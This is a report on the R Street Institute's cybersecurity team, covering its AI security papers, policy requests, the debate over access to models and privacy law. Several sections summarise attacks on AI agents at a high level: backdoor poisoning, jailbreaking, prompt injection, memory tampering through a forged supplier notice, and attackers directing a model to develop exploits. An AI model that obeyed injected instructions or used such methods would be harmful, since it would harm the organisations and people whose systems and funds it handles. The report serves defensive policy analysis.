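# The R Street Institute's cybersecurity team on AI security

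## The team, its people and its approach

The R Street Institute, founded in 2012, is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that describes itself as "pragmatic, center-right" and promotes free markets and limited, effective government. Its Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team was meant to draw attention to cyber vulnerabilities and protect the sensitive information of individuals and government "in a way that enhances economic growth and innovation", according to the institute's *Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats* page. The team supported federal and state data rules that it thought reasonable, above all a national privacy law, and opposed what it saw as government overreach. From autumn 2023 it applied the same outlook to artificial intelligence, both as a tool for attackers and defenders and as a technology that needs defending.

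### Terms and agencies

Most of the team's AI work concerns AI security, which means protecting AI systems, their data and whatever they connect to from attack, theft and misuse. AI safety is broader and covers preventing harm from AI systems in general, including harm that involves no attacker. For a hospital model that reads scans, security failures would include a thief copying the model or someone slipping false scans into its training data (an attack called data poisoning). If the model misses tumours in patients unlike those it was trained on, without any tampering, that is a safety failure. The distinction is less clear in practice, and the team's papers sometimes conflate the two terms.

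An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. While a chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, an agent might also look up the order, send the email and change the delivery date. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published. R Street's papers often call such models "open-source AI".

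Two federal bodies come up often in the team's work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance, most of which is voluntary for companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the government's civilian networks and helps operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure defend theirs. Both work with industry mostly by giving advice, which makes them natural partners for a think tank that wants better security and fewer rules.

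### Staff, 2020 to 2026

Before the cyber team had its present name, R Street had a National Security and Cybersecurity team under Jim Baker. Politico (2020) reported that Tatyana Bolton joined it in October 2020 as managing senior fellow from the U.S. Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to rethink national cyber strategy. By April 2021 Bolton was policy director of Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats, apparently the same team renamed, and the R Street Institute (2021) announced that Ayan Islam was coming from CISA as her associate director. The R Street Institute's *Tatyana Bolton* profile lists the team's subjects in those years, including data security and privacy, 5G networks, content moderation, and state and local cybersecurity, but not AI.

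Bolton later moved to Google, and Brandon Pugh became director in the first week of January 2023. He had been a senior fellow and policy counsel on the team, and before that a legislative lawyer in New Jersey. The R Street Institute's *R Street welcomes Brandon Pugh as new director* (2023) does not mention AI either. The team turned to AI during that year, while Pugh was also hiring. Amy Chang, who had run cybersecurity operations at JPMorgan Chase and served as a Navy intelligence officer, joined as a senior fellow in June, as the R Street Institute (2023) announced. Haiman Wong, a data scientist and threat analyst from the bank Northern Trust, followed in November, according to the résumé Wong (2026) submitted to a House committee. Steven Ward, a lawyer and former police detective who had worked as a computer forensic examiner, covered privacy. These four were the whole team in mid-2024.

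R Street reorganised its cybersecurity team in 2025. Early that year, the institute advertised for a head of its Technology and Innovation team. The advertisement, *Senior Director Technology and Innovation*, described cybersecurity as a "project" within that programme which the new director would "develop and grow". R Street hired Mark Dalton, a computer scientist who had been chief engineer for undersea warfare cybersecurity at a U.S. Navy research centre. By April 2025 he was leading both the technology and cybersecurity portfolios, according to his R Street profile, *Mark Dalton*.

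Pugh's next job became public only in June, when Smith (2025) reported it in *Army Selects Brandon Pugh as Principal Cyber Adviser*. The U.S. Army's *About the Office* page confirms that he is Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of the Army, a post that Congress established in 2020. Its holder advises the secretary and the Army's chief of staff on all cyber matters and reviews and certifies the Army's cyber budget. The dates show that R Street had put cybersecurity under the innovation team's director before Pugh took up the Army post, so the change was not an improvised response to his appointment.

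Wong then did most of the AI security work. Between late May and the end of July 2025 R Street published Wong's study of AI agents, a commentary on the White House's AI Action Plan and an explainer on open-source AI. Wong was still a resident fellow in March 2026. That month, in *Testimony Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee on the Legislative Branch*, Schuman, Wong and Vitka asked the House to give congressional staff password managers and security keys for their personal accounts. By July the R Street Institute's *Haiman Wong* profile listed Wong as a former resident fellow.

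That same month the cyber programme's page named two scholars, Dalton and Ed Tarnowski, both with innovation-team titles. Tarnowski came from EdChoice, an education policy group, and writes on technology issues, including cybersecurity and AI. There is no sign of a later hire to rebuild a separate team. The R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published on 4 November, had seven authors, including Dalton, Tarnowski and Adam Thierer, the innovation team's best-known writer. R Street presented all seven as technology and innovation scholars. R Street still publishes on AI security, and the R Street Institute's *AI Security* listing shows new pieces by Dalton and Tarnowski through October 2026, but these come from the innovation team. The cyber team's own writing on AI runs from the autumn of 2023 to the first months of 2026.

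### The working group

That writing began with the Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence Working Group. R Street announced the group on 3 October 2023, in a statement reprinted in AIwire's *R Street Institute Launches Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). R Street planned six months of meetings, monthly at first, on how defenders and attackers use AI, which laws and bills already applied, and what policymakers should do next. Wong, who joined after the launch and became a co-leader, says the group actually ran for nine months.

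The group had 15 members. Three came from R Street itself: Pugh, Chang and, from the innovation team, Thierer. Three worked in Congress, for Representative Jay Obernolte, Senator Joe Manchin and the minority side of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Google, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the defence technology firm Shift5 and the software trade association SIIA each had one member. Three were academics, from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley. The other two were a representative of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general at the Center for a New American Security. Six of the 15, including all the congressional staff, served as advisers.

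The members reflect a fair spread of Washington opinion, with industry well represented, but they didn't necessarily agree with everything that came out of the sessions. R Street published a series of articles "inspired by" the sessions, on subjects including current uses of AI in defence, risk tolerance and governance. It is safest to read the recommendations in these articles as R Street's own, not as the position of Google or a senator's office.

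The R Street Institute's article *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance* is the closest thing to a final report. It divides the subject into three areas.

The first is securing AI infrastructure and development, meaning the data, models and networks that an AI system depends on. R Street thought the main obstacle was that nobody had agreed how to audit an AI system. Without common standards and reliable metrics, two auditors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was secure. R Street therefore wanted government and industry to fund research into ways to measure how well protected the data are, how hard the model is to steal and how well it withstands attack. It also asked for separate security frameworks for different industries and an assessment of the risks of both open and closed models.

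Responsible use comes second. R Street used the term to mean that organisations follow voluntary best practices, and it named some practical obstacles. Key terms, including "open source", had no settled definition, so companies could not tell what complying with a standard would involve. Old government and corporate systems often could not run newer AI security tools, and AI-generated code was bringing vulnerabilities into cloud services. To address these problems, R Street proposed agreeing on definitions, replacing the old systems, watching for new kinds of attack on AI, and using AI to check cloud configurations.

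The third area is workforce skills. Too few people understood both AI and security, and small businesses were the least able to find or train them. R Street recommended training in the law and ethics of AI as well as the technology, especially for government staff, the military and their contractors. It also favoured AI-driven training and digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems that let defenders study attacks without breaking anything.

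Few people in the field would object to any of this, which is also its weakness. The article sets no priorities and estimates no costs. Its forecast that autonomous AI agents would emerge "in the next decade" was also cautious, since Wong was publishing a study of their security by May 2025.

### Risk tolerance

The series centres on risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation accepts in exchange for the benefit of using AI. The R Street Institute's *Balancing Risk and Reward* breaks it into three tasks: deciding which risks are acceptable, who makes that decision, and how to assess a risk and then accept or reduce it.

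The article compares a company that sells an AI system for diagnosing illness with one that uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. Under what R Street calls a tiered liability regime, the first would face stricter liability and heavier reporting duties than the second, because a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, while a badly chosen advertisement is a nuisance.

The exercise also serves a political purpose for R Street, because considering how much risk is tolerable before calling for a law leaves open the possibility that published guidance or an awareness campaign would be enough. The article then compares several ways of managing the remaining risk.

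| Approach | What it involves | Drawbacks R Street names |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based framework | Companies voluntarily follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and adapt it to their needs | None |
| Safeguards in design and deployment | Developers test systems for security before release and build in protections | Cost, delay, and users who bypass or remove the protections |
| Licensing | High-risk applications such as facial recognition need a government licence, with testing and outside audits | Bureaucratic delay and compliance costs, hardest on small firms |
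| Company liability | AI companies answer for harm their systems cause or help others to cause | Slower innovation, and lawsuits brought for profit |
| Tiered liability | Liability rises with the nature and severity of the harm | Ambiguity, uneven enforcement, an edge for large firms |

R Street endorsed none of the three legal options and called for more discussion of all of them. But its comparison is slightly uneven, because it lists a drawback for every option except the voluntary framework. An obvious drawback is that a company that would rather not spend money on security can decline to follow the framework.

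Risk tolerance is a natural idea when the organisation that accepts a risk also bears the consequences, as when a firm decides how much to spend on protecting its own trade secrets. It fits the diagnostic company less well, because patients bear most of the risk and have no say in how much of it the company accepts. R Street recognised that someone has to decide who sets the acceptable level of risk, but its article leaves open who that should be. The answer largely determines whether risk tolerance leads to guidance or to regulation.

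### From discussion to requests

In January 2025, Wong and Pugh turned the group's themes into a two-page list of requests to the new administration and Congress, the R Street Institute's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump’s Second Administration* (2025). They asked NIST to set risk-tolerance parameters for federal bodies, which would settle who decides how much risk is acceptable in the government's own use of AI, but not in private companies' use.

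This list repeats many of the governance article's general proposals and names the agencies that would carry them out. NIST would develop the metrics for data security, model protection and resistance to attack. CISA would write industry-specific frameworks with the agencies that oversee each sector, while "avoiding a top-down regulatory approach". NIST and CISA would jointly specify what security researchers may lawfully do when they build or test AI, and would write a voluntary framework for state and local governments.

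Half of the document covered AI, and the other half covered cybersecurity rules in general. Companies often have to report the same incident to several regulators under requirements that overlap or even conflict. Wong and Pugh suggested that Congress authorize one body, such as the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, to bring independent regulators together and pilot a common set of baseline rules.

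The list shows that, to the cyber team, "limited government" meant an active government that advises, funds and coordinates but mostly does not compel private firms. Wong and Pugh wanted light obligations on companies and a good deal from the state: new standards for handling training data, money for research partnerships, more domestic data centres, modernised government computers and a larger offensive cyber capability at the Department of Defense.

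The evidence behind these requests is second-hand. The team's papers synthesise other people's research and expert discussions, and they report no experiments of the team's own. The January 2025 list links to Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, Morgan Stanley, the trade press and R Street's earlier articles. Its most striking claim is that AI has already cut the time needed to analyse a cyber incident "from minutes to milliseconds". The working group's earlier article on current uses, the R Street Institute's *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity*, had said only that AI could bring this speed-up, and Wong and Pugh give no measurement of their own to show that it had happened. The team had the skills for original data work, as Wong had worked on a text-mining analysis of 75,590 internet domain name disputes at American University. At R Street, the team produced policy studies, explainers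 and regulatory comments, so their factual claims are only as strong as their sources.

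## AI in cyberattack and defence, and the security of AI agents

The cyber team bases most of its requests to government on the argument that a broad American restriction on AI would mostly hold back network defenders. The team reasons that AI helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers ignore American rules.

Wong and Pugh made this argument in their January 2025 priorities paper for the R Street Institute. They asked Congress and federal agencies not to limit AI's uses in cybersecurity by accident, "as some proposals have done", but didn't name any. In the 2025 Action Plan comments, which the R Street Institute (2025) sent to the White House on 15 March, they gave the example of anomaly-detection software, which learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags anything unusual. This software has relied on machine learning for years, so a rule meant to keep risky AI out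 of power stations might ban it too if the drafters defined AI loosely.

To show how attackers use AI, Wong and Pugh quoted a February 2024 report by OpenAI on hacking groups tied to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The groups had used generative AI to translate technical papers, collect public information about intelligence agencies, get help with code and look up ways to hide a program running on a computer. These uses were fairly modest. They also took place on an American company's service, and OpenAI's report is about disrupting them, which weakens the idea that restrictions bind only defenders. The team's argument is stronger against rules on which tools defenders may install than against limits on who may use a powerful model.

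The March comments repeated much of the January list and extended parts of it. Wong and Pugh now wanted NIST's guidance on acceptable risk to help private companies as well as federal agencies, though still only as advice. They asked for standard toolkits so that organisations without a security team could run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also wanted CISA to publish voluntary guidelines to help users tell likely threats from hype.

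### Where the figures come from

The team's numbers for defenders' gains are weaker than they look. The January paper claimed that AI had cut incident analysis from minutes to milliseconds, but the claim can't be traced to any measurement. In March, Wong and Pugh wrote only that AI tools "can" do this, and again named nobody who had timed an analysis. The nearest vendor claim is more modest and covers only part of incident analysis. In Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), an executive of the security company CrowdStrike said its product cuts triage, the first sorting of alerts into real threats and false alarms, from minutes to seconds.

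Wong and Tiffany Saade, a Stanford graduate student, give two other figures in *The Rise of AI Agents*, a study the R Street Institute published in May 2025. They write that security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have improved false-positive rates by up to 70% and saved more than 40 hours of manual triage a week. Both figures come from a VentureBeat article, which took them from companies that sell security software.

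The 70% figure comes from Ivanti, whose research found that organisations using AI triage "can" reduce false positives by up to that much. In its article, VentureBeat does not report how many organisations Ivanti studied or how many false positives they had before using AI triage.

The 40-hour figure comes from a CrowdStrike (2025) press release, which explains the calculation in a footnote. The company multiplied the average number of alerts its tool sorted by five minutes, its own staff's estimate of how long a person needs for each. Forty hours therefore equals 480 alerts a week. CrowdStrike did not compare analysts working with and without the tool, and it did not subtract time spent checking the tool's decisions. Some checking is necessary because, although CrowdStrike reports that the tool agreed with the company's experts more than 98% of the time, that could still leave nine or ten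 disputed alerts in every 480.

The tools may still be useful. Wong and Saade cite a worldwide shortage of more than 4 million cybersecurity workers and a survey in which over 80% of respondents reported burnout, so even a much smaller time saving would help. Their best evidence of what agents can do comes from late 2024, when Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams reported that an agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Other people can inspect a software flaw, which they can't do with a vendor's estimate of time saved. However, the ability to find such flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

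### The four layers of an agent

Wong and Saade describe an agent as four components built on top of a large language model. Perception takes in data, reasoning decides what to do about it, action carries out the decision through other software, and memory keeps a record for later use. They then sort attacks by the component each one affects.

The main danger at the perception layer is bad data. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of data poisoning, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data, and the model behaves normally until it meets that trigger. Wong and Saade also count altered images as data poisoning, such as a picture that a vision model misreads because a few pixels were changed. That is a separate attack, because it can work on a model that has finished training, and cleaning the training data would not stop it.

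Agents also carry supply-chain risks, because many companies build theirs on a model that somebody else trained and inherit any flaws in it. Wong and Saade cite a flaw that the security firm HiddenLayer found in early 2024 in a file-conversion service on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. An attacker could have used it to hijack models that other people submitted for conversion. Wong and Saade add that such an attack might help someone get instructions for building a nuclear bomb, but they don't explain how.

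The reasoning layer runs on ordinary software and has the same flaws. Wong and Saade point to PyTorch, a framework for building and running models, and to hosting sites that accept uploads without proper checks. In early 2024, researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face that could place malicious code on users' machines.

Other attacks at this layer target the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to imitate it, without seeing its parameters. Model inversion reconstructs personal information from the training data. In jailbreaking, an attacker uses carefully worded prompts to get past a model's restrictions or work out how it makes decisions. Agents and chatbots both face these attacks.

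Agents differ most from chatbots in the action layer, because a manipulated agent can move money or change files. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions, and the agent does something outside its intended purpose. The damage depends heavily on how much access the agent has. An agent that only needs to read a calendar but can also delete email has excess privileges, and anyone who hijacks it gains them too. Attackers may also exploit a flaw to gain access that nobody granted, as researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed might be possible on Google's Vertex AI platform.

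Agents reach other software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange requests. If an API doesn't properly check who is sending a request, an attacker can intercept or alter the traffic. Wong and Saade imagine a ransomware group changing transaction records through a bank's fraud-detection API without setting off an alarm.

Attackers can tamper with an agent's memory, either by editing the database directly or by feeding the agent false information that it then saves. An agent may also keep data it should have deleted or never collected. This can break privacy law even without an attacker, so it is partly a safety problem as this report uses the term.

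### How one bad input spreads

Wong and Saade argue that an AI agent's memory makes errors compound, because whatever goes wrong in the agent's other three layers can be stored as fact.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a fraudster slips a forged notice of new bank details into the documents the agent reads. The perception component takes in the notice without flagging it. The reasoning component concludes that the supplier has changed banks, and the action component sends the payment. Memory then stores the new account number and a record of an apparently successful payment. A month later, the agent looks up the supplier, finds the account it used last time and pays the fraudster again. Deleting the forged notice would not help by then, because the false account number is in the agent's memory.

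The mechanism is plausible and is the study's most useful idea about agents, but Wong and Saade offer no experiment and no estimate of how often it happens. The example also shows a weakness in sorting attacks by layer. The forged notice enters through the perception layer and does its damage through the action layer, so a company that gave each layer to a different team could easily have nobody watching the whole path.

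### The remedies and the problem of ownership

Wong and Saade want the White House to direct NIST, the Department of Labor and industry regulators to write voluntary guidelines for each sector. The guidelines would help organisations decide when an agent may act alone, when a person must approve its actions and who is responsible if it fails. Wong and Saade also want CISA to expand the forums where companies share information about agents, including anonymised incident reports and attack test results, and to help produce free testing tools. They want Congress to fund research on problems such as protecting an agent's memory.

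Wong and Saade's technical proposals are mostly about monitoring. Developers would give each agent an identifier, similar to a serial number, and log the data it collects, the tools it uses and the memories it recalls. Tools originally built to catch a language model's false statements would look for suspicious reasoning before the agent acts on it. Another technique, automated moving target defence, keeps changing details such as network addresses so an attacker's knowledge of the system goes out of date. They also recommend giving agents narrow permissions, testing them in an isolated environment and having a way to undo their changes.

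In the supplier case, good logs would let an investigator trace the account number back to the forged notice. But somebody has to pay for the logging. The study acknowledges that although companies have strong incentives to secure their own products, many agent risks cut across several companies' systems and "lack clearly defined ownership or liability".

Wong and Saade use this point to justify public research funding. Research can show how the forged notice got through, but not whether the model's developer, the agent's vendor or the paying company should have stopped it. Voluntary guidelines don't settle this either, because they call for each organisation to assign responsibility, and each can reasonably assign it to one of the others. This is the strongest objection to the study's programme, and Wong and Saade don't answer it.

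There is still a reasonable case for starting with guidance. A detailed law written in May 2025 would have been designed for the agents of that time, and guidelines are easier to revise. Critics think the threat is now too urgent for voluntary measures. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, calls for every business that uses enterprise software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. It says Congress should "require", or at least strongly encourage, action.

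Information sharing depends on CISA having enough staff to run it. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) list restoring the agency's workforce and funding among their top five recommendations to the administration and Congress. Wong and Saade had proposed more work for CISA five months earlier but did not discuss whether it had enough staff.

### The July 2025 AI Action Plan

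The White House published its AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 policy goals, on 23 July 2025. Wong welcomed it in the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), mainly because it treated cybersecurity as necessary for AI progress rather than as a compliance exercise.

Several of the plan's measures resemble what the team had asked for. It called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where operators of critical infrastructure could exchange warnings about AI-related threats, similar to the information sharing Wong and Saade had proposed two months earlier. It also directed CISA to add AI-specific risks to its playbooks for handling incidents and software flaws, and promoted AI with security built in from the start ("secure by design") in defence and intelligence. The plan also called for the government to work with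 leading developers to evaluate their models for security weaknesses and dangerous uses.

The overlap is partial. The playbooks are for federal agencies, whereas the team had wanted sector-by-sector guidance for private industry. Wong's analysis doesn't mention AI agents or who is liable when they fail.

The resemblance is not evidence that R Street influenced the plan, and Wong doesn't claim that it did. Other groups had answered the same White House request and were just as pleased. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) also says that the administration's orders reflect many of the institute's key issues. Wong's main reservation was that implementation would depend on whether agencies and companies followed through over time.

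### Agents after 2025

Parts of the May 2025 study are now out of date. Wong and Saade described security agents as "still largely supervised by human analysts" and as copilots that support analysts without replacing them. This was already doubtful for some products at the time, because the VentureBeat article they took their figures from reported that tools from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Trellix were isolating and fixing threats without human intervention. A later VentureBeat article said the first level of alert triage was passing to software, with people setting limits on what it could do.

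Attackers' use of agents has changed at least as much. Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed*, from a consultancy that sells incident response, cites research in which attackers gave Claude vague, unskilled prompts and left it to scout targets, develop exploits and collect data. The OpenAI report that Wong and Pugh had quoted described much more limited uses, namely help with translation and coding.

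The study's cautious forecast about repairs has held up better. Wong and Saade expected AI to automate parts of patching eventually, and in June 2026 Aspen Digital still found repair lagging behind the discovery of flaws. Their advice on narrow permissions has, if anything, become more important, because a person who must approve every step can't keep up with a fast agent, while withholding permission to make payments works however fast the agent acts.

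### Who gets the strongest models first

By mid-2026 the argument about restrictions had become one about access, which Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute's innovation team took up in a June article for the institute. In April Anthropic had announced that it would at first offer Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to only 50 organisations. It later expanded this to 200. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tarnowski complained that in practice this shut out everyone, including American defenders. The models became available again on 1 July.

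Tarnowski argues for wide access to AI models. In his example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank has the advantage because it can run the model on its own source code and permanently fix the flaws it finds. Limiting access to selected organisations denies that advantage to everyone else, and small organisations are the most likely to miss out. He also argues that limiting access rewards developers for lobbying when they should be competing to build better models.

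He also argues that the limits don't stop attackers. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Aisle, a start-up that sells vulnerability repair, tested eight cheap open-weight models on a flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. Anthropic had used the flaw to showcase Mythos, and all eight models detected it.

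Aisle's test supports less than Tarnowski concludes from it, because the company gave the models the relevant code, and much of the difficulty in finding a flaw is knowing where in a huge program to look. His two claims are also in tension. If cheap open models match Mythos, defenders can use them too and lose little by waiting. If Mythos is much better, both defenders and attackers lose a lot by waiting. Tarnowski needs the gap to be small for attackers and large for defenders, and the bank's access to its own code explains only part of such a difference.

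Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, defend managed access because it gives defenders a head start. AI already finds flaws faster than people can patch them, so releasing a model to everyone at once could leave many known flaws unpatched. They agree with Tarnowski that keeping the model from most defenders does not solve the problem by itself, and warn that the time gained will be wasted unless someone sorts the findings and gets the fixes to the organisations that need them. This seems the better account of the problem, since it addresses the slower work of getting flaws fixed.

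Federal policy moved towards managed access in the same month, when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June encouraging developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their strongest models. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the government may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An abandoned May draft had offered federal agencies and critical-infrastructure defenders up to 90 days, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026).

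Parts of the order are close to the cyber team's earlier requests. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) lists an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and wider access to AI defensive tools for state and local authorities. The early-access scheme is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the detailed framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. Without the text, a hospital or a small water company cannot know whether it could qualify as a trusted partner.

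## Data privacy law and open-weight models

The cyber team favored voluntary guidance for most uses of AI but wanted Congress to pass a binding law on personal data, mainly for security reasons. A foreign government that steals or buys enough records about Americans can combine them to learn things that no single record reveals, and AI speeds this up.

### Personal data as a security risk

The argument is older than the team's work on AI. *Congress Needs to Start Caring About Our Privacy* (Gimovsky, Krejsa and Simpson, 2021), a study that Tatyana Bolton edited for R Street, included a section called "Privacy is Security and Security is Privacy". In *Economic Danger Zone* (2023), Pugh quoted the study when he told a House subcommittee that a hostile state could combine data to identify intelligence agents. In R Street's 2025 Action Plan comments, Pugh and Wong added that countries like China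 could use AI to infer quickly "who might be an intelligence asset".

They didn't explain how, but software that has learned what ordinary movement looks like could, for example, flag a foreign official's phone and an American diplomat's phone that turn up in the same hotel once a month. An analyst would struggle to spot that pair among millions of phones. The software could do it using only location records from commercial apps.

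In a filing of 27 March 2025 to a House working group on privacy, the R Street Institute (2025) listed other uses of such data, including blackmail, targeted disinformation and more effective cyberattacks. Pugh, who signed the filing, pointed out that recent federal measures deal only with commercial sales of Americans' data. They neither limit how much data companies collect nor require them to protect it, so thieves can still steal it.

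The evidence for the threat is mostly statements by officials, such as a former FBI director's remark that China has probably stolen the data of any given American adult. Pugh and Wong cite no case in which AI exposed a source, though governments would rarely publicise such a case.

### The law the team wanted

In *House AI Task Force Meeting on Privacy, Transparency, and Identity*, Pugh (2024) gave Congress five conditions for a federal privacy law. The law should cover only privacy, leaving AI measures to other bills. It should leave room for unforeseen uses of data. It should give people rights over their data and let them see how companies collect, use and transfer it. Small firms should be able to comply with it, and it should preempt state and local privacy and data-security laws.

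The two March 2025 filings added detail. Pugh and Wong opposed AI-specific clauses because they thought privacy rules should cover all technologies. They wanted a general duty to secure data, since existing federal duties cover only certain industries. Pugh proposed adjusting that duty to the sensitivity of the data and the company's resources.

Pugh wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to handle enforcement. Companies would get a chance to fix a violation before paying a penalty, and those that followed industry best practice would have some legal protection. Individuals would have no right to sue, because Pugh thought such lawsuits were open to abuse.

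The team's position is less settled on data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need. In 2023 Pugh praised a bill that limited collection to what was necessary or proportionate to provide a service or for a defined list of purposes. By 2025 he and Wong were warning against "rigid data-minimization rules" that might restrict AI.

### Preemption, minimisation and the SECURE Data Act

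Representative John Joyce, who led the working group that Pugh had written to, introduced the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026. The bill resembles the team's list. It would preempt state laws, give individuals no right to sue and, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026), impose data-security duties. Adam Thierer endorsed the bill the same day in the R Street Institute's *Congress Has a Fresh Chance to Pass a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law* and called full preemption its most crucial feature.

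On the TeachPrivacy blog, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, makes the best case against preemption. He thinks most state privacy laws are weak but says states are beginning to strengthen them, while Congress has left its laws on student records and electronic surveillance badly out of date. He adds that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets states set stricter rules and that nobody is pushing to change this. Hawaii's consumer protection office also fears that a federal ceiling would stop the state from responding to new technology, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

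Pugh answered in the March 2025 filing that a federal minimum would leave companies dealing with the federal law and up to fifty state variants. He cited an estimate by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, that each additional state law costs a start-up from $15,000 to more than $60,000. He responded to the claim that the state laws were nearly identical by saying that the differences mattered and that states could amend their laws quickly.

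The cost is a fair concern, especially for small firms. But if AI keeps changing what an adversary can infer from data, being able to amend a law quickly also helps security, and Pugh counts it only as a burden. He did want states to keep authority over some areas. Solove quotes a clause from the SECURE Data Act that displaces any state law that "relates to" the Act's provisions, and Solove thinks it could affect thousands of laws.

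The objection to the bill's loose data minimisation rule is even stronger. The rule limits companies to collecting data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) that this lets companies collect whatever they like as long as they mention it in a privacy policy that few people read. Pugh told Congress much the same about privacy notices in 2024.

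Pugh responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that a strict rule could block legitimate uses and couldn't account for future needs. But he also wrote that data a company never collects is "less at risk", and his filing contained a possible compromise in which security work would be on a list of permitted purposes. Congress could then tightly limit other collection without stopping a bank from using data to catch intruders. For a team that wants a privacy law mainly for security reasons, a tight limit with exceptions seems a better fit than a loose one.

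The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In September, an expert from the privacy association IAPP called the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). Similar efforts failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states did not want to lose their states' laws. *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that neither party can pass a privacy law without the other.

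On 3 December, Congresswoman April McClain Delaney announced a narrower bill on data that the federal government holds (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws has grown from 19 in Pugh's March 2025 count to 22 by June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the SECURE Data Act before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

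### Privacy-enhancing technologies

The team also promoted technologies that let organisations learn from personal data while revealing less of it. Steven Ward explains three of them in a March 2025 study, *Leveraging AI and Emerging Technology to Enhance Data Privacy and Security*. He begins by showing that people can still be identified after their names are deleted. In 1997 a computer scientist identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymous" insurance data with the public voter roll.

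**Differential privacy** takes a dataset and a question and returns an answer with random noise added. A parameter called the privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), sets the amount of noise. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In other words, one person's record can't change the probability of any answer by more than a factor of e^ε.

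Ward illustrates this with a basketball team's shooting percentage but doesn't calculate the noise. The calculation is easier with a count. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its 1,000 patients have a certain illness, and the true number is 100. A snoop already knows whether each patient except Anna is ill, and 99 of them are. If the clinic publishes 100, the snoop learns that Anna is ill.

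The clinic instead adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Adding or removing one ill patient changes the count by at most 1, so the clinic sets the scale of the noise to 1/ε. With ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the clinic might draw +3 and publish 103. Any published number is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if Anna is ill as if she isn't. A snoop who started out 50% sure that Anna is ill can therefore end up at most 62% sure (1.65/2.65).

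| ε | 95% of published counts are within | Most a snoop can be sure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 of the true count | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6 of the true count | 62% |
| 5 | 0.6 of the true count | 99% |

Adding noise makes the answers less accurate, which matters most for small groups. An error of six hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but ruins a count of ten. Each further answer also weakens privacy. If the clinic answers the same question ten times at ε = 0.5, with fresh noise each time, the total budget is 5 and the snoop could become 99% sure. Ward recognises both problems and suggests that neural networks could place the noise better. That might make the answers more useful, but it wouldn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

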